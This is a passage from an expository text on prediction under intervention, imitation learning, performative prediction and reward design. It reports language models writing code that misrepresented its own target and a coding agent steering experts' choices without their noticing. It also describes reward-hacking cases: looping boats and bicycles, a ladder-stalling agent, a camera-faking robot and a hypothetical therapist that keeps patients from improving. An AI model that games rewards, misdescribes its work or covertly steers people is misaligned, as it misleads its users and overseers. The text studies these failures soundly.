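where $\mathbf{1}\{T=0\}$ is 1 for an untreated person and 0 for a treated one.

The most demanding assumption behind these equations is *conditional ignorability*, which means that among people with the same $X$, the decision to intervene was unrelated to how they would have fared. This fails if hotline workers respond to something that never enters the database, such as fear in a caller's voice. Suppose the 1,000 people still have an average risk of 50% without help, but workers can tell that 200 of them have a risk of only 10%, and help everyone else. A model trained on the unhelped people would then put the whole group's risk at 10%. The agency can't detect this error from its records, because they don't show how the helped people would have fared without help.

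*Overlap* means that, for every kind of person the model will score, some went without the intervention. If a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, it has no data on how those patients fare without it. The method also assumes that the recorded outcome is the outcome under the decision actually taken, and that helping one person doesn't change another person's outcome. An agency can check overlap in its data, but to judge whether ignorability holds, it has to know how its staff made their decisions.

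### Asking a language model to frame the problem

Analysts now ask language models to write prediction code, and if an analyst leaves the target unclear, the model chooses it. Zhang and Coston tested whether models choose well. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a prediction problem, a list of the columns in the data and ten example rows, then asked for Python code. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in September. They made 30 requests for each prompt and dataset, collecting 9,240 responses in total.

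There were three settings. In child welfare, the model should predict the risk that somebody will report concerns about a child again within six months if the hotline does not investigate. In health care, it should predict what a patient's care would cost without enrolment in a care programme, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. In employment, it should predict what a person would earn without a job-training programme. Code counted as correct if it used any of the three repairs described above. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses. In the main check on the newer models, it agreed with a human author on this measure for 104 of 105 responses.

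The seven versions of the prompt differed in the amount and kind of guidance they gave. The most basic version described only the general setting and the data. Three others also described in ordinary language how interventions affect outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions. Of these three, one left the target implicit, one stated it briefly and one defined it in detail. A fifth version gave the target in mathematical notation, along with the ignorability assumption. A sixth included an instruction to train on untreated cases and the reason for it. The last gave the target, the assumption and the procedure. The table shows the percentage of responses with correct code.

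| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare, older models | Health care, older models | Employment, older models | Child welfare, newer models | Health care, newer models | Employment, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Context, target implicit | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Context, target stated briefly | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Context, target in detail | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
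| Formal target and assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without guidance, even the newer language models usually built the wrong predictive model in child welfare and health care. Of their 34 correct child-welfare responses, 24 came from Claude Opus 5.5 and 7 from Claude Fable 5.1. The other three models gave only 3 correct responses in 90 attempts. The newer models did better in employment, which may be partly because they already knew the job-training data, which are well known in research on cause and effect. Although Zhang and Coston disguised the data, they suspect that the models had seen that research in training.

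A few sentences of context brought the newer models close to 100%. They could evidently use the statistical method, but did not reliably do so unless the prompt drew attention to the effect of the intervention. This is encouraging for analysts who understand decision dependence, but those who have never heard of it are the least likely to include that context in a prompt.

The models often mentioned in their explanations that interventions affect the recorded outcomes, but wrote code that ignored the problem. Without guidance, the newer models did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of health-care responses and 14% of employment responses. In one employment response, the model wrote code that trained on everyone's earnings, even though it wrote in the explanation that the code "does not estimate earnings without training".

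Giving such a warning is at least honest, and the models arguably did what the prompt asked. In child welfare, the barest prompt told them to predict the column for repeat referrals. But many responses that mentioned the problem did not warn that the code failed to estimate the outcome without intervention. Such warnings appeared in all 21 of the employment responses with this mismatch, 63 of the 86 in child welfare, and only 25 of the 60 in health care. An analyst who runs the code without reading the explanation carefully would miss even these warnings.

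Misleading responses were rarer. Zhang and Coston classed a response as misleading if it was presented as estimating the intended outcome but either its code did something else or its explanation described the code inaccurately. Among the older models, 3.8% of responses were misleading without guidance and 8.1% with the three prompts that gave context. The rise makes some sense, because a prompt that names the target supplies wording that a response can repeat even when it is inaccurate. For the newer models, the rates were 1.1% without guidance and 0.15% with context.

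When the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases, nearly all of them did. But only 2.4% of correct responses from the older models, and 21.1% from the newer ones, named any assumption the method needs. An analyst could receive the right code without learning that unrecorded judgements by hotline workers might invalidate it.

Zhang and Coston did not run the code in their study, so they did not measure how far the faulty predictions would be from the right ones. In the health-care data, only about 0.9% of records involve enrolment, so ignoring the programme would make little difference for most patients. The study also tested only one kind of framing error, so a health-care response could receive full marks and still predict cost instead of need, the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019.

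### Experts working with an AI agent

An expert might notice if a language model frames a problem badly. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts make framing choices themselves. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

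*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the task's four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. The analysts had to choose whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which comparison method to use, which farms to cover, and whether to weight farms by their production. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned a preference.

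Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report a figure of 92% for the outcome measure, the choice of target. The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the recommendation depended on the earlier choices, and in an exploratory analysis the randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

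When asked to justify their choices, most of the analysts left out this influence. Although 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. Many analysts may not have had an opinion yet. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

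The agent may have less influence in ordinary work than in this study, where the researchers had told it to argue for one side, the analysts were new to the subject of farming, and just under a third of them had no more than two years' experience of analysis. But an agent can have consistent preferences without being instructed to. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same agent, its preferences could lead them to settle the same question in the same way across many studies.

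The trial did not test whether experts would also accept an invalid analysis from an agent, such as one that ignores decision dependence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) provides some evidence from a small study of 20 professionals, who all used the same agent for the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less of the test as a result.

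Zhang and Coston recommend checking the code itself, regardless of how it is explained, to see which column the model predicts, which records it trains on, how it weights them, and how it treats past decisions when it makes a prediction. This would catch a model trained on the wrong people, but not an agent's influence over a choice between two valid targets, because that choice contains no error to find. For such choices, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own.

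## What changes when the system itself acts

An analyst can read a model's code before running it, and a doctor can overrule a risk score. When a system carries out its own choices, people may not have time for these checks. Its actions also help determine what data it receives next. Choosing well requires predicting what an action would cause, which records of other people's actions may not show. The system's predictions can also change the outcomes they are about.

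### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A classifier that mislabels one image in a thousand is no more likely to make a mistake after its first one, because that mistake doesn't affect the next image. But a driving system that steers too far to the left gets its next camera image from the wrong part of the road, and it may have seen few such images in training.

One common way to train such a system is *imitation learning*, in which it learns to predict what an expert would do in each situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total penalty for its mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total penalty of a policy. In the situations the expert encounters, the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with probability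 $e$ per step.

Up to its first different choice, the imitator follows the expert's path exactly. The chance of at least one different choice in $T$ steps is at most $eT$. After that, the imitator may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, or at most $T$ in total. Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\text{imitator}) - J(\text{expert}) \le eT \times T = eT^2$$

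With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10. If the car leaves the road at its first mistake and never gets back, the expected extra cost is about 4.9, because the first mistake usually comes partway through. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40, and the worst case does grow this fast, up to a constant factor.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on the expert's driving. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the process repeats. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

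Now let $e$ be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Start with the expert in control throughout, and hand the steps over to the learner one at a time. Each extra step adds at most $eu$ to the expected cost, so

$$J(\text{learner}) - J(\text{expert}) \le uTe$$

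If a wrong action adds at most 1 to the total loss, then $u = 1$ and the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. But if a car can drive off a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is 10 again. The comparison also assumes the same error rate in both cases, although the expert may be harder to predict in the unusual situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

More recent work has shown that plain imitation can do better or worse than the original bound suggests. Let $\rho$ be the chance that an imitator departs from the expert at any point in a run. The extra cost is at most $T\rho$, and the older argument bounds $\rho$ by $eT$. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) bound $\rho$ directly. They prove that with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models, this bound falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, whatever the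 length of the task. The bound on the extra cost is then proportional to $T/n$ rather than $T^2/n$.

This result requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, a model that can reproduce the expert exactly, and one set of parameters for all steps. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, correcting the learner in the situations it reaches itself brings no general improvement. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$.

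Often no available model can reproduce the expert, such as when a small model imitates a large one or a robot lacks information the expert had. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) call this misspecification in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, though the fault is in the set of models, not the objective. They prove that errors can then grow again with the length of the task, $T$. Even if one of the available models is close to the expert, training may choose another whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor of about $T$. Any objective that adds up losses step by step has this weakness, including those used by methods like DAgger. Another method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical.

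Robots have a further difficulty because they choose continuous quantities, such as angles and forces, and can never match an expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. In the paper's simulation of a hard case, doing nothing eventually worked better than any learned policy. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better than those that chose one at a time, and the paper proves that sufficiently varied demonstrations also limit the problem. But in an unstable system, no method that learns only from demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth.

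### Language-model agents and their own histories

A language-model agent chooses its next action by reading everything that has happened so far. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that the agent's situation therefore includes its own earlier thoughts and actions, as well as the state of the files it is working on. An agent can end up in an unfamiliar situation just by writing something that the expert it was trained to imitate would not have written.

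Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier mistakes lead to later ones. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50%. The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Wrong answers earlier in the conversation did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

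Training agents on corrections in situations they reached themselves can help in realistic work. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to fix bugs in real software. At each turn, a random draw determined whether the student or a stronger teacher model acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The student learned to predict the teacher's action at every turn, including those where the student acted. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9% after plain imitation. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%.

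The situations the student itself reached may not account for all of this gain. Another method, in which the student always acted and the teacher only gave feedback, reached 23.4% with the smaller model, hardly better than plain imitation. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students failing early, so that the teacher mostly commented on hopeless attempts. Letting the teacher take some turns kept more attempts on course.

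### Copying the people who did well

Another way to build an agent from records is to copy the people with the best results. Suppose 1,000 people each play a game once. Half choose a safe option that always pays 60 points. The other half choose a gamble that pays 100 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. About 50 people score 100, and all of them gambled. An agent that imitates players with at least 90 points will therefore always gamble, and will average 10 points when the safe option would have given it 60.

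The agent has learned how likely each action is given a high score, but choosing well requires the expected score for each action. Selecting high scorers favours risky actions because it removes the records of players who took the same risk and lost. If the cut-off were 50 points instead of 90, the 500 safe players would also count as successes, and the imitator would gamble only about 9% of the time.

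Many developers filter training data in a similar way. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the plain imitation method used only the teacher's attempts that passed the software tests. Such filtering does little harm if passing depends mainly on what the agent did, but more if it depends on luck.

Even keeping all the records may not be enough. In a changed version of the game, 400 of the 500 gamblers have a secret tip that guarantees a win, so they all score 100. About 10 of the other 100 gamblers also win, which brings the gamblers' average to 82 points and makes the gamble look better than the safe option. But if all 1,000 people had to gamble, only the 400 with the tip and about 60 of the other 600 would win, for an average of 46. An agent that never gets the tip would average 10.

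Statisticians distinguish between *conditioning* on an action and *intervening* to set it. If $A$ is the action and $Y$ the score, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A = \text{gamble}] = 82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(A = \text{gamble})] = 46$$

The first is the average score among people who chose to gamble, which a forecaster needs to guess a gambler's score. The second is the average score if everyone had to gamble, which is useful to someone deciding whether to gamble. The two differ here because the tip affected both the choice and the result, just as fear in a caller's voice could affect both a hotline worker's decision and a child's risk.

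If a coin toss decides who gambles, the two averages agree, because the coin toss has nothing to do with the tip. An agent can try an action and see what happens, which a model trained only on records cannot do. In medicine, such trials can kill patients. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, recommend "prediction under intervention", the kind of estimate the child-welfare hotline needed. They would ideally train such models on randomised trials. Even with good causal estimates, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated.

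### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used records from the city of Breslau to make a table of a person's estimated chance of dying at each age, which he used to work out what a life annuity should cost. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, use the table to show that people can predict outcomes from past patterns without knowing the physics behind them. The table had no effect on how long the people of Breslau lived, but a hospital's survival predictions may well affect how long its patients live.

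A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its users like. Performativity is the effect of the new model on future data, which distinguishes it from decision dependence, the effect of past decisions on the training data.

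Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the data that arise once people use the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on an example $z$. A model $\theta_S$ is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, and a model $\theta_O$ is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss after its own effects:

$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}[\ell(z;\theta)] \qquad\qquad \theta_O \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

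Retraining a stable model on the data that result from its use leaves it unchanged, but a different model might have led to data that are easier to predict. Neither stability nor ease of prediction measures whether people are better off.

A hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues shows that a model's predictions can be accurate while their use harms patients. A hospital has few machines that supply a patient's blood with oxygen, so it doesn't offer them to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0% for these patients, which is accurate, and further retraining doesn't change the prediction.

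This model is also performatively optimal for these patients, because its loss is zero. Suppose 9% of them would have survived on the machine. A prediction of 10% would have saved nine in every hundred, but its average squared error would have been about 0.08. Minimising prediction error would therefore favour the model under which all these patients die.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients and still appear to work well. In their main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond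 better to radiotherapy. The centre has withdrawn the treatment from the people it helped most.

An example with invented numbers shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. When everyone is treated, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months. If the fast group goes untreated, its survival falls to 30%, and overall survival falls from 60% to 50%. Hospitals often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so the model appears to have improved, because the difference between the groups has grown.

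In other circumstances, a rise in the AUC is a good sign. The table gives the paper's results for a simple setting where the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
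| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes warnings that help prevent the outcome they predict. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will drop and doctors prevent it, the model looks less accurate because it has helped, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy might switch it off.

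Another common check is *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% have the predicted outcome. This check would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not affected outcomes, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only where it made no difference. Any model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, must therefore lose some calibration. The researchers recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Their theory covers only simple cases, but these are enough to show that accuracy after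 deployment does not establish that a model is safe.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes self-fulfilling predictions that change how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. If doctors withdraw care from a patient who is predicted to die and would have died anyway, the death looks the same in the records as one that treatment could have prevented, so the hospital can't learn from its records which predictions were right.

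### Instrument, adviser and agent

The same learned model can be an instrument for scientists, an adviser to someone making a decision, or part of an agent that makes the decision itself. The table compares typical cases.

| | Instrument | Adviser | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A predicted protein structure | A hospital risk score | A coding agent that edits files and runs commands |
| Who checks the output | Scientists, often with an experiment | The person who makes the decision, often with little time | Often nobody before each action, though tests or a reviewer may check the result |
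| How fast it takes effect | Often after months or years | Once somebody acts on it | At once, and the next action builds on it |
| Whether people can undo it | Usually, by correcting the claim | Sometimes, but not if a patient has died for lack of treatment | An edit to a file, usually; a car crash, no |

A mistake in the target does more damage when fewer people review the system's output before it takes effect. The health-care algorithm discussed earlier predicted cost instead of need. If a researcher had used it only to study which patients were sickest, the result would have been a misleading paper, which somebody could have corrected. As an adviser, it influenced who got extra care, but doctors could still use their own judgement about many of the patients. An agent that decided by itself who got extra care would remove that judgement, and its decisions would shape the records used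 for the next round of training.

One objection is that these categories overlap. Scientific instruments steer action too, since researchers choose experiments by their results, and some protein-design programs use predicted structures with no person in between. An adviser can also amount to an agent. If a hospital treats everyone whose score $f(x)$ is above a threshold $\lambda$, then the rule

$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

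is a policy in the full sense, even if a nurse carries it out. The health-care algorithm worked this way for the patients who qualified automatically. Formal authority to disagree may not help much either, given how often analysts working with Claude Code chose the option it favoured.

The objection is right that the label alone settles little. OpenAI's boat was fully autonomous, but it raced in a video game and hurt nobody, whereas a risk score that doctors follow without question can cost lives. But the differences in the table remain real when they come in degrees, and the bound for imitation learning gives a rough idea of how much one of them matters. Suppose a reviewer checks an imitating system every $k$ steps and puts it back on the expert's path if it has strayed. Each stretch of $k$ steps then adds at most $ek^2$ to the expected cost, and there are $T/k$ stretches, so the total is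 at most

$$\frac{T}{k} \times ek^2 = eTk$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, a single check at the end leaves the bound at 10. A check every ten steps lowers it to 1, and a check after every step lowers it to 0.1. These bounds hold if the reviewer notices every departure and can reverse it. The reviewer has to see any irreversible action before the system carries it out.

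## Writing down a decision problem: reward, horizon and actions

An imitator needs an expert to copy. If there is no expert, or the designers want better results than the expert gets, they can write down a reward and let the agent search for actions that earn it. They then have to decide how far ahead the agent should look, which actions it can take, and whether it should receive any reward before it finishes the task. Each of these decisions can change which policy is best.

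### Horizon and available actions

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait 30 steps for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, the later reward is worth $10\gamma^{30}$ now:

$$10 \times 0.9^{30} \approx 0.42 \qquad\qquad 10 \times 0.99^{30} \approx 7.4$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy takes the reward of 1, and with 0.99 it waits for the reward of 10. The best choice changes at about 0.926. If the task ends after 20 steps, the reward of 10 never arrives, so the agent should take the 1 whatever the discount factor.

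The effect of $\gamma$ also depends on the length of a step. If a self-driving car chooses an action once a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 30 seconds away counts for 74% of its full penalty. If the car chooses ten times a second with the same $\gamma$, the crash is 300 steps away and counts for about 5%. Speeding up the controller without changing $\gamma$ therefore makes the car give less weight to later events.

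Designers often pick the discount factor $\gamma$ for reasons unrelated to the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly all the papers it reviewed discounted future rewards, which is common because it helps deep networks learn. The usual advice for a task with a natural end, such as a drive, is to leave discounting out of the definition of success.

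The available actions matter just as much. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor. If it can only drive and vacuum, the best policy is to vacuum. If the designers add an arm that can reach the camera, the robot may earn the reward sooner by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. The reward was flawed from the start, but the robot could not exploit the flaw without the arm.

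### Rewards for progress

When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that starts by acting at random may never find it. Designers therefore add bonuses for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it is what went wrong in the boat race. Randløv and Alstrøm describe an earlier case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent earned a reward for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each approach without reaching the goal.

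Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based bonuses avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels, because each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

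$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In an endless task, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Either way, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts, so they don't change which policy is best.

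Suppose a bicycle is 10 metres from its goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential equal to minus the distance. Standing still earns a bonus of $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ at every step, which totals 10 over an infinite horizon after discounting. Riding straight to the goal also earns 10 in bonuses, plus the reward for arriving, so standing still has no advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says these bonuses are safe because any loop earns exactly zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says more carefully that steps in a loop may earn something, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

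Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based bonuses are the only safe form for a designer who knows nothing more about the environment. For any other bonus based on the agent's moves, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains intuitively why potentials are harmless. Some simple learning algorithms keep an estimate of how good each action is. Adding the potentials to the initial estimates leads to the same updates as giving the bonuses, so the potentials act like a starting guess that experience can later correct.

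The theorem covers the best policy, which training may not find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can steer an agent away from the useful parts of its environment and slow its learning without limit. Practical systems may also meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, adds a term of this form but estimates the potentials and applies the term to whole attempts, so the guarantee is only approximate.

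Language models can now write reward functions, but these may not have the safe form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts two kinds of bonus that such rewards may contain. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, though it may still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus the agent can collect at every step is riskier, because finishing the task late can then yield more total reward than finishing early.

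### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a useful step can produce the worst possible policy.

Their example has three states. In the first, the agent waits and earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1%. Success takes it to a preparation state, which costs 1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which pays, say, 100 and sends it back to waiting. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over a very long run. The best policy always moves on. For every 100 steps of waiting it spends one step preparing and one at the goal, so its average is

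$$\frac{100 \times 0 - 1 + 100}{102} \approx 0.97$$

Suppose the designer, knowing that preparation leads to the goal, gives it a reward of 5 instead of $-1$. A policy that always moves on now appears to earn $(5 + 100)/102 \approx 1.03$ per step, while one that stays in the preparation state appears to earn 5. Training would favour staying there forever, which earns a true reward of $-1$ per step, the lowest of any policy. Any preparation reward above about 0.99, less than 1% of the reward for the goal, has the same effect.

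The general result concerns a written reward that mixes the true reward $r(s)$ of a state with its *value* $V(s)$, a measure of the rewards that can be expected to follow from it:

$$\hat r(s) = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta V(s)$$

However small the share $\beta$ is, the best policy for $\hat r$ is the worst for $r$ if the reward at the goal is large enough and the chance to pursue it comes rarely enough. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever an agent can't return to the goal often but can stay in a state that leads to it.

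An agent rewarded for progress can sometimes earn more by stalling partway than by finishing the task. This seems to have happened in experiments by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people's judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder could fail in the same way. Patients may wash their hands again and again, and treatment often starts by asking them to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. If each short success earns a reward, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist can earn more by never moving past the first exercise.

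A designer can use a potential to give the same hint safely. Suppose the designer keeps the reward of $-1$ for preparation and gives that state a potential of 5, with no discounting. The agent gains 5 when it enters, nothing extra while it stays, and loses 5 when it leaves, so it no longer gains by lingering. But the designer must know which parts of the reward are hints. People's choices reflect both what they enjoy and what they expect to be useful, and a reward learned from those choices doesn't separate the two.

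### Which goals fit a single reward

A designer who never confuses means with ends might still have a goal that no reward can express. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

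They start with preferences between *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that give each history some probability. The preferences have to meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does when the same chance of C replaces part of each.
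- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: adding the same first step $t$ to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1, which doesn't depend on what comes later.

The first four are the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They guarantee a utility $u$ for each whole history. The fifth makes it possible to split the utility into steps. If $h$ is everything that follows the first step $t$, then

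$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $r$ is a *Markov* reward, meaning it depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented by such a reward if and only if they meet all five conditions. The reward and the discount factor both follow from the preferences, so an engineer who changes the discount factor to speed up training may be changing the goal.

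Some ordinary goals cannot be expressed as a single reward. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping the chance of a crash to at most 1% a day. Plan A earns 50 with no risk, and plan B earns 100 with a 2% risk, so the company chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxi goes out at all. Plan B then earns 50 on average with a 1% risk, which is within the limit, while A earns only 25, so the company switches to B. This switch violates independence, so no single reward can reproduce it. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A designer can impose such a limit as a constraint, separate from the reward.

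Completeness is also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward can't represent a goal whose parts can't be compared. For example, someone may have no view on how much mercy would make up for a given loss of justice, which differs from finding the two equally good.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approached the question from the other end, by looking for tasks that no Markov reward can capture. One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. Put as a story, a robot enters one room and then another, and presses a left or a right button in each. It should press different buttons in the two rooms, and either order will do. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ those in the second. Then

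$$\underbrace{(L_1 + \gamma R_2) + (R_1 + \gamma L_2)}_{\text{the two acceptable policies}} = \underbrace{(L_1 + \gamma L_2) + (R_1 + \gamma R_2)}_{\text{the two unacceptable policies}}$$

Both sides contain the same four rewards. The acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

The problem arises because the robot's state omits which button it pressed first. If the designer adds this information, a reward of 1 for pressing the other button in the second room is enough. Adding missing information to the state fixes many failures of this type, but it also gives the system a larger state to learn about.

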